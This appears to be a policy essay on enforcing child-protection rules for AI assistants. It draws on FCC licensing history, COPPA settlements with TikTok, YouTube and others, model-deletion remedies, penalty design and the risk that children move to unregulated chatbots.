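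Congress made refusals to renew a license even less likely in 1996. The FCC must now renew one unless the station has committed serious violations or a pattern of smaller ones, and it may not consider another applicant until it has turned down the current owner.

Closing a station was too severe a penalty for these offenses, and stations knew that no commissioner would shut down one with a million viewers over a commercial for a toy garage. The FCC instead used fines, which averaged about $430 per reported violation.

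A drafter can copy the idea on a smaller scale for AI companies. A court could order a company to switch off one feature for minors, such as memory or unprompted messages, until the assistant passes a new test. Regulators would be more willing to ask for that than for a shutdown, since adults would keep their service. The company would also have a good reason to pass the test quickly.

### What COPPA cases have cost

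The table lists some of the best-known COPPA settlements. The last column shows roughly how long each company took to earn the amount it paid.

| Year | Company | Amount | Main remedy | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Musical.ly | $5.7 million | Delete children's data and videos, keep records for ten years | Not public |
| 2019 | YouTube | $170 million | Have channel owners label children's videos | 4 days, from advertising alone |
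| 2022 | WW (Kurbo) | $1.5 million | Delete the data and the algorithms built on it | Half a day |
| 2022 | Epic Games | $275 million | Turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teens, accept outside audits | 20 days |
| 2023 | Amazon (Alexa) | $25 million | Delete inactive child profiles, stop using deleted recordings | 23 minutes |
| 2025 | Disney | $10 million | Review the labels on its YouTube videos | 1 hour |
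| 2026 | TikTok | $300 million, plus $100 million on a condition | None | 3 days, for the $300 million |

Some of these comparisons are rough. Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, is privately held, so its figure uses 2020 revenue disclosed in a lawsuit. TikTok's uses $33 billion a year, a number from Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million to vacating a 2019 order* points out that Fairplay doesn't say which parts of the business the number covers. Disney's total revenue is also the wrong comparison because it includes theme parks, while the case concerned some mislabeled videos. It would be better to compare each penalty with what the company earned by breaking the rule, but nobody has published that.

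A fine deters a company if it exceeds the gain from the violation divided by the chance of getting caught. The FTC usually brings a handful of COPPA cases a year. The 2018 study of 5,855 children's apps found that more than half, about 3,000, were potentially violating the law. If the FTC sued five of them a year, each would have a 1 in 600 chance of a lawsuit, and the fine would have to be 600 times the yearly gain. Courts won't impose that on a small developer. Large companies are much more likely to be sued, so larger fines can deter them. For small developers, cheap automated testing would probably deter more violations than higher penalties.

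### TikTok, a company sued twice

Musical.ly was an app for making short music videos. Until October 2016, it had a tab that listed other users within 50 miles, and anyone could message them, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. Thousands of parents complained that their children had opened accounts without their knowledge. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the advertising industry's own review unit asked the company to change its practices and took the matter to the FTC when the company refused.

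The company settled in February 2019 for $5.7 million, which the FTC called its largest penalty in a children's privacy case. By then the Chinese company ByteDance had bought Musical.ly and merged it into TikTok. All five commissioners voted for the settlement, but Jones Day's *FTC Issues Record Fine for COPPA Violation* notes that two suggested the FTC should have held executives personally liable.

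The settlement was a consent decree, an agreement that a judge turns into a court order. If a company breaks such an order, a judge can hold it in contempt and punish it directly, without a new lawsuit. The decree permanently barred the company from violating COPPA and let the government demand documents and testimony on 14 days' notice. The version the FTC published required only one full compliance report, a year after the order. The company then had to report certain corporate changes and keep records for ten years.

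In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance, calling them "repeat offenders". It alleged that since 2019 TikTok had knowingly let children open regular accounts, had collected email addresses even from children in its restricted Kids Mode, and had often ignored parents who asked it to delete their children's accounts. The government said millions of children under 13 were using the regular app. According to PPC Land, TikTok's reviewers allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child.

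The government filed a new case seeking civil penalties, although it could already have sought contempt under the decree. The contempt power went largely unused, much like the FCC's power over licenses.

The two sides settled on August 21, 2026, for $400 million, without TikTok admitting fault. TikTok would pay $300 million at once and the remaining $100 million only when a judge cancelled the 2019 decree. The settlement added no new duties. Citing unnamed sources, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that TikTok offered $1 billion in 2024, along with changes in how it treated young users, and that the Biden administration turned this down because it wanted more. If the report is right, the government settled two years later for less than half the money and none of the changes.

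Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, called the settlement "a major victory for American children and parents". Josh Golin of Fairplay said TikTok had "bought its way out of protecting children's privacy". Golin's claim overstates the effect, since COPPA would still have applied to TikTok without the decree. But the company would no longer have faced contempt or been subject to the government's right to inspect it.

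The Justice Department gave several reasons for cancelling the decree. The conduct dated from 2014 to 2018, and since January 2026 an American-controlled joint venture has run TikTok in the United States, with ByteDance holding 19.9 percent. The department said TikTok's age checks had improved. A TikTok employee swore that the company had made every user without a recorded birth date supply one, that software scanned profiles, captions and private messages for signs of young users, and that the company regularly banned tens of thousands of suspected children. The department also argued that the executive branch decides when to stop enforcing an order.

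The argument about ownership is weak, because courts hold successors to a company's obligations so that a sale can't erase them. The argument about age checks is better, but PPC Land notes that the filing gave no figures for how many bans were correct or how many children remained on the platform. A judge therefore had no evidence beyond TikTok's own assurance that it no longer needed monitoring.

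The payment terms weakened the government's position. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, observes that either the government had negotiated an extra $100 million if it could end the supervision, or TikTok valued its release at that much. The department would collect the $100 million if it persuaded a judge that supervision was unnecessary, but its motion never mentioned the figure.

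Reuters' *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026) reports that Judge George Wu wrote in a tentative ruling on September 18 that without more detail the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy". At the hearing on September 21, he refused to end the decree on the government's request alone and said it had given him no information about why he should, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. The first $300 million of the $400 million deal did not depend on his cancelling the decree, although MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes him as rejecting the whole deal.

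In December, the *New York Times* traced that $300 million after TikTok paid it, according to EconoTimes' *TikTok Settlement Requires $300 Million Upfront Payment* (2026). A Justice Department spokesperson said TikTok had agreed during the talks to send the money to a National Park Service account that funds President Trump's construction projects in Washington, including a White House ballroom and an arch. The settlement agreement names the Treasurer of the United States as the recipient and doesn't mention the projects or the Park Service. Bull's *Trump admin defends use of TikTok settlement funds for DC beautification projects* (2026) reports that the administration has defended the arrangement. ABC News' *Trump administration eyeing $400M settlement from TikTok for DC 'beautification'* (2026) had described the plan in May, citing unnamed sources.

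Attorney General Pamela Bondi wrote in 2025 that settlements should "first and foremost" compensate victims, redress harm, or punish and deter. A government that can spend a settlement on projects it cares about has a reason to prefer cash to changes in the product. A law on AI assistants should state where penalties go, for example into a fund that pays for testing. It should also bar settlements in which a company's payment depends on ending an order against it, and release a company from an order early only if it shows a judge measured results, such as how many children its age checks miss.

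### The states' settlement with Meta

Later in August 2026, during the trial in Oakland, Meta and the states that had sued it proposed a much larger settlement. If the judge approved the deal, Meta would pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, and the total could reach $17.1 billion. Meta would also change its products and admit the outside auditor.

The smaller sum is about 30 times what TikTok agreed to pay. The cases aren't equivalent, since the states also sued Meta under their own consumer laws, but the states had some advantages that the Justice Department gave up. They had won the right to a trial, and witnesses were describing Meta's internal studies in open court, so Meta had a good idea of what it would lose by continuing the trial.

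Even so, $12.2 billion over ten years averages about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue a year, which the company can treat as a cost of doing business. The product changes and the auditor probably matter more, though it will take years to find out whether they help children. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, so the cap grows with the company. For Meta, one maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly the whole settlement. But European regulators haven't often gone near their limits. Ireland, for example, fined TikTok €345 million over children's privacy in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *TikTok will pay $400mn over children's privacy*).

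### Federal agencies, states and families

The FTC has the most experience, and just one of its orders can cover the whole country. But to seek civil penalties, it normally has to refer the case to the Justice Department, and in the TikTok case that left the settlement to the president's appointees. MLex notes that the FTC had voted 3-0, with two abstentions, to refer the case, and that one of the abstainers, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency.

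COPPA also allows state attorneys general to sue. They have done so on their own and alongside the FTC, as New York did against YouTube. But while a federal COPPA case is pending, a state can't bring its own COPPA case against the same company over the same violations, so a slow or weak federal case can delay a stronger state one. States can still sue under their own laws. According to PPC Land, a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to pay $567 million toward repairing harm to teenagers.

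Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, before New York's chatbot law or the main provisions of California's SB 1119 had taken effect. States evidently don't have to wait for Congress or the FTC before testing their powers against an AI company. The disadvantage is that children's protection varies by state, because some attorneys general may have two lawyers or none to spare for technology cases.

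Families can sue over an injury, but COPPA gives them no right to sue for a privacy violation. California's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, as enacted, let an injured person claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Private suits can push companies to act quickly. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and asked for parental controls, among other things, and OpenAI released some about a month later. Critics had already been pressing the company, so the suit may only have sped up the release. But private suits come after a child has been hurt, and many end in confidential settlements, so other parents learn nothing from them.

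All three routes are worth keeping, mainly because the first two depend on politics. In 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. In 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's stations to apply early for license renewal, and whatever its reasons, threatening a station's license puts pressure on its news as well as its children's programs. State enforcement can be political too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices. An official who can fine a company heavily over how its assistant talks to children can also use that power to influence what the assistant says about him.

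With several enforcers, a company may pay twice for the same conduct, and one that settles with the FTC can't be sure that others won't sue. A law can address this by requiring courts to consider earlier penalties when setting new ones. It shouldn't let the first settlement block other enforcers, or companies will seek out the most lenient one and settle there.

### Deleting data and models

When a company has built a product from data it shouldn't have collected, a fine still lets it keep the product. Ordering it to delete the data and anything derived from them takes away that benefit. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2022 it ordered WW to delete both data and what had been derived from them.

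For a large language model, how much a company would lose depends on when it trained on the children's conversations. A company usually trains a general model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it with a much smaller set of examples. If it used the conversations only for the adjustment, it can go back to an earlier copy and repeat that stage without them. If they were in the original training text, it would have to start again, and it would lose a model that also serves adults and businesses. A remedy that harsh would probably go unused, like the loss of a license.

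A rule can make deletion practical by requiring companies to record which data went into each version of a model and to keep an earlier copy. A company without those records couldn't show that a cheaper fix would work, so a court could order a more expensive one.

Because deletion can also destroy evidence, the court should have an outside custodian hold a sealed copy until any suits over the assistant's conversations end.

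### Large penalties for unclear offenses

Under SB 1119 a company can owe $5,000 for each child it negligently affects, and a single fault could quite possibly affect more than 100,000 children. If a million young Californians used one chatbot and its age system mistook 12 percent of them for adults, the rate reported for OpenAI's early system, 120,000 children would get the adult version and the company could owe up to $600 million. The company would argue that it had used a method the law allows and that a mistaken estimate isn't negligence, and most of the litigation would probably be about that.

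OpenAI or Google could survive such a penalty. A companion app that earned $10 a year from each of 100,000 children would owe 500 years of that revenue. It would go bankrupt and pay almost nothing, so the penalty would have as little effect as Apitor's suspended one. COPPA has a worse version of the same problem. Its maximum of more than $50,000 per violation would exceed $5 billion for 100,000 children, and no settlement has come close. In practice, companies and the enforcer negotiate down from these figures, which favors companies with good lawyers and leaves a lot to the enforcer's discretion.

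That discretion is most dangerous where the rule is unclear. SB 1119 forbids flattery "disproportionate to the context", and reasonable people can disagree about whether a given reply to a lonely ten-year-old breaks that rule. Facing a penalty of $5,000 a child, a cautious company will either strip all encouragement from its assistant or keep minors out. Governor Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill to avoid the second outcome. An enforcer who dislikes a company could also find excessive flattery in almost any polite assistant.

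The full penalty per child should therefore apply only to duties that anyone can check against a record, such as keeping memory off, ending a session after an hour and not selling conversations. For matters of judgment, such as flattery, the enforcer should first send the company examples of the replies it objects to and allow perhaps 60 days to fix them. The penalty would then apply to children affected after that deadline, up to a fixed share of the company's revenue.

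Critics are right that such grace periods leave the first offense unpunished. That is reasonable when the offense is an overly warm compliment, but the grace period shouldn't cover replies that encourage self-harm, which are too serious to go unpunished and also much easier to recognize.

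## Preparing for companies and children to leave the regulated services

A company that faces a penalty for each child its assistant flatters can fix the assistant or announce that children may not use it. Children can also leave if the safe version takes longer to sign up for or is less fun. Regulators should estimate both losses before a rule takes effect, as they would the cost of audits. If a ten-year-old gives up on a safe tutor and uses a general chatbot instead, the rule has probably made her worse off, and researchers who study only the tutor will miss this.

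### Banning children on paper

After COPPA took effect in 2000, many general websites added a line to their terms requiring users to be at least 13. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that getting a parent's verified consent is rarely worth the cost for a free service, while setting a minimum age costs almost nothing. When children enter false birth dates, the company has no actual knowledge that they are there.

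The big chatbot companies have copied the minimum age. OpenAI's privacy policy, as *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* quotes it, says its services are not "directed to, or intended for, children under 13". Perplexity promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to delete a child's data if it learns it has any. But none of the five chatbots in that study blocked a user who said she was a child, and more than half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. A drafter should therefore assume that most children will keep using a product designed for adults after a ban of this kind. Google's terms are better because they let younger children in through parent-supervised accounts instead of refusing them.

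Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, went further and announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November, using age checks to identify them. It then offered them interactive stories in which they choose what happens next. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* describes this as a brief ban followed by a more limited format. Parents of teenagers who had died were suing the company at the time, so the decision is also evidence that lawsuits can lead a company to withdraw a service from children before any regulator acts. There seems to be no public count of how many teenagers stopped using such apps and how many moved to another one.

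### What happened to children's videos on YouTube

The best evidence about producers comes from YouTube's 2019 settlement with the FTC. From January 2020, YouTube removed targeted advertising, comments and several other features from videos labeled "made for kids". Some channels that tried turning off targeted advertising beforehand lost 60 to 90 percent of their advertising revenue.

Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of them had released only children's videos, 597 had released both children's and other videos, and the rest had released no children's videos. The researchers measured how much the first two groups changed after the settlement, then subtracted the change in the third. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the channels equally, such as the usual January drop in uploads.

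Children's channels released 18 percent fewer videos than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by 20 percent. In 2020, 17.5 percent of them released nothing, compared with about 5 percent of the channels that had never made children's videos. Channels that made both children's and other videos could switch more easily, and 36 percent of them stopped making children's videos.

The children's channels that stayed also reused more old material and wrote fewer of their own captions, which help deaf children and children learning to read. Output of original videos fell by about a quarter. The *Management Science* version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports the same falls in uploads and views, but a slightly smaller drop in originality.

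Smaller channels lost the most:

| Children's channels | Videos released | Views | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | down 24% | down 36% | down 46% |
| Largest quarter | down 11% | no significant change | no significant change |

Even the smallest quarter of the channels were among the world's top 100,000, so these were not hobbyists. Large companies such as Disney could also earn money from merchandise or from showing their videos elsewhere. Small channels had depended on YouTube's recommendations to reach children who would like their videos, and YouTube had rebuilt those recommendations to work without personal data.

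The 20 percent drop is an average across channels, and the biggest channels kept their viewers, so children's total viewing probably fell by much less. Children had fewer channels to choose from, and more of what they watched came from the largest ones.

The study has some weaknesses. Its sample comes from a list made in 2021, which leaves out channels that had already collapsed and so probably understates the damage. The pandemic began two months into the new regime. Some advertisers may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the gap. However, comparing children's channels with their own previous year gave nearly the same fall in uploads. A separate study of 1,676 educational channels by Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer found a smaller fall of just under 10 percent.

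The researchers can't separate the effect of losing advertising revenue from the effect of losing the other features. This matters because COPPA allows a company to use some identifiers to personalize content, so it may not have required YouTube to remove all of those features. YouTube also applied the changes to adults who watched children's videos, and to viewers worldwide. The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the groups that had complained to the FTC, argued that Google had chosen a way of complying that put the burden on independent creators. Creators also worried about the FTC's warning that they could face a penalty of up to $42,530 for mislabeling a video.

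Small makers of AI tutors and toys similarly depend on a few large model companies. A model company worried about a new rule might remove memory and voice from every children's product built on its model, or stop selling to those products' makers at all. A drafter should ask the model companies what they plan to do before the rule is final, and write down which features the rule allows.

### Children who changed medium

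As cable spread, children left the broadcast networks for Nickelodeon, Cartoon Network and the Disney Channel. These channels offered children's programs all day, while the networks offered them for a few hours on Saturday. Cable channels had to obey the caps on advertising but had no duty to air educational programs, and the streaming services that followed had neither obligation.

TVREV's *From Public Interest To Corporate Compliance*, a scornful trade commentary, says the networks decided that making their own children's shows was a losing business and handed their weekend mornings to an outside supplier, Litton Entertainment, now part of Hearst. It says this one company produces the educational programs on ABC, CBS, NBC and The CW, mostly cheap shows about wildlife, travel and science.

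The rules probably caused few of these departures. The networks made their deepest cuts to educational children's programs in the 1980s, when the FCC did not require them to air any. Children would have preferred a channel full of cartoons with or without the three-hour guideline. A rule-maker weighing a rule's downsides should count only the departures it causes, which is why Johnson and colleagues needed a comparison group.

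But the duty to educate stayed with the stations, because they had the licenses, even after most of children's viewing had moved elsewhere.

### Why children may never arrive

Many children may never use the protected children's version of an AI assistant, because by the time it appears they will have settled on the adult one. Hallitschke and colleagues call this "protective-design pre-emption" and suggest five causes.

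- **Late arrival.** ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Khanmigo followed in March 2023, but at first only for American adults, and Estonia's upper secondary students waited until January 2026 for their learning app.
- **Habit.** In a study of high school students, a good opinion of AI predicted whether they meant to use it but not whether using it became a habit. A child may therefore approve of the safer assistant and still open the usual one.
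- **Access.** General chatbots are free, and some are built into apps such as WhatsApp and Snapchat. Children's versions often need a subscription or an adult's permission.
- **Usefulness.** A tutor that discusses only schoolwork can't help with a birthday invitation, and it may run on an older model.
- **Friends.** Parents who oppose AI in schools will pay for it once their child's classmates have it.

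A rule against simulated affection in companion chatbots may drive away the children it is meant to protect. In one study, adolescents found a chatbot less likeable when it disclosed that it had no feelings, and those who preferred the warmer style reported poorer relationships and more distress. I would still keep the rule, because without it those children would be left with the simulated affection, but the risk that they will leave makes the defaults of general chatbots more important.

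Hallitschke and colleagues base their argument on existing surveys and say that nobody has yet measured the effect. Their most striking figure also needs correcting. They write that even where children have a child-specific platform, only 4 percent name an educational one as the AI they use most. But Common Sense Media's survey gives the 4 percent as a share of all the children asked, including those who had never had such a platform. The survey also found that 38 percent had tried an AI learning tool. If everyone in the 4 percent is among them, about one in ten children who have tried such a tool use one more than any other AI, which is still low but more than twice the figure the paper gives.

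### Estonia's learning app

Estonia is the best test so far of whether students will use a protected assistant, because its government gave them one for free. The program, AI Leap, adapted ChatGPT for upper secondary schools so that it prompts students to think instead of giving them answers. According to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, the developers had found before the launch that students didn't want to use it.

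A pilot in ten schools in late 2025 was more encouraging. Ivo Visak, who runs the program, told the Estonian nonprofit e-Governance Academy that students enjoyed the tool and trusted it more, and that many worried about how much thinking they were already leaving to AI. Apolitical, a website for public servants, reports that students had activated 7,700 accounts by March 2026 and were using just under half of them weekly. The program had planned to reach about 20,000 students in its first year, so perhaps one in five of the intended students used the tool weekly.

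Students still used other platforms more often. A Korean summary of an OpenAI report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), reports a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 for the app and a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning the share of users who would warn others off the app exceeded the share who would recommend it by 27.5 percentage points. Only 182 people answered, and OpenAI cautions that satisfaction is not evidence of learning.

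### What a consent step could cost

Suppose a new rule requires a children's assistant to ask for a parent's consent. Of every 100 children who would have used it, 40 never get access because a parent ignores the message or gives up halfway. Twenty of those children switch to an unrestricted general chatbot, and the other 20 use nothing instead. The figure of 40 is invented, but the even split has some support. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults who cut down on social media and YouTube spent about half the time they saved on other phone apps.

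Suppose also that 4 percent of the children would get a seriously harmful reply in a year without the consent step. Parents who consent also choose stricter settings, which cut the rate to 2 percent. On the unrestricted chatbot, the rate is 10 percent.

| Group | Children | Yearly risk | Children harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the consent step** | 100 | 4% | 4.0 |
| Stay, with consent | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
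| Move to the unrestricted chatbot | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Use nothing | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| **With the consent step** | 100 | | 3.2 |

A regulator that studied only the children's assistant would see the risk fall by half. Across all 100 children, harm falls by a fifth, and most of the remaining harm happens to children who left. If 28 of the 40 children who left had moved to the unrestricted chatbot, instead of 20, the consent step would have prevented no harm overall, and if more than 28 had moved, it would have increased harm. The table also counts the 20 children who use nothing as successes, although some of them have lost a tutor that was helping.

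Real figures would be inexpensive to collect. A company can randomly assign families to different approved consent methods and report how many finish each one, though it can't lawfully skip consent for some children under 13 as an experiment. Finding out where children go when their families don't finish takes a survey of children, since the company can't see them after they leave. For New York's chatbot law, the first survey has to happen before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, to provide a baseline for later results.

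### Protecting children who move

Default protections on general assistants would probably help the most. In the example, halving the unrestricted chatbot's risk to 5 percent cuts the total from 3.2 to 2.2, even if no children return to the regulated services. Nearly two-thirds of the children in the Common Sense survey named ChatGPT or one of Google's products as the AI they use most, so rules for just two companies would cover most American children. This would inconvenience adults, but only slightly if the defaults were ones they barely noticed.

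A second approach is to make the protections follow the child from one service to the next. With ITIF's child flag, a child who left an AI tutor for another assistant would already be identified there as a child. ITIF wants the flag used only to block age-restricted content, so a drafter would have to require any assistant that receives it to turn on its protections for children. Some foreign apps would ignore the flag, and it would not help a teenager who borrows a friend's laptop.

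Public money can replace income that a rule takes away. When YouTube settled, it promised $100 million over three years for children's videos, but the small channels still shrank. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the state and private companies each pay half the cost of Estonia's program. That was enough to build a protected assistant, but students still preferred other assistants. Funding is likely to work better when a class uses an assistant together and the teacher chooses it.

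The losses of YouTube's smaller channels are a good argument for giving small firms more time. But a small companion app exempt for five years is an obvious place for children to go when the large ones become stricter. I'd give small firms more time for paperwork, such as audits and long risk assessments, but apply the basic rules about secrecy, selling and self-harm from the first day. The threshold should be based on the number of children using the product, since an app with little revenue can have a million young users.

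### Exits that a rule should cause

The rule is meant to make some companies leave. If a companion app makes money only by keeping lonely children talking past midnight, children are better off when it closes. *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*, by Fairplay, the campaigners behind the YouTube complaint, similarly argues that the settlement shows the way people make media for children has to change. Johnson and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that losing videos matters less if the videos were addictive or harmful, and they didn't try to measure the value of the privacy children gained.

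ITIF replies that a ban also cuts children off from support when no adult is available, and that children often get around bans. Both sides could be right about different products, so it matters whether a rule drives out the bad ones in particular. The YouTube settlement didn't, because it reduced the income from every children's video regardless of content. More than a quarter of the children's channels were educational, and their output and views fell about as much as those of the other channels.

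A rule aimed at a harmful feature should be more selective about which products it drives out. If the law forbids assistants to plead with a child who says goodbye, an app that depends on such pleas may lose most of its young users, but a homework tutor loses nothing. Before a rule passes, its drafters should publish which kinds of products they expect to leave and which they expect to stay. If products they expected to stay, such as homework tutors, start leaving, the rule needs changing.
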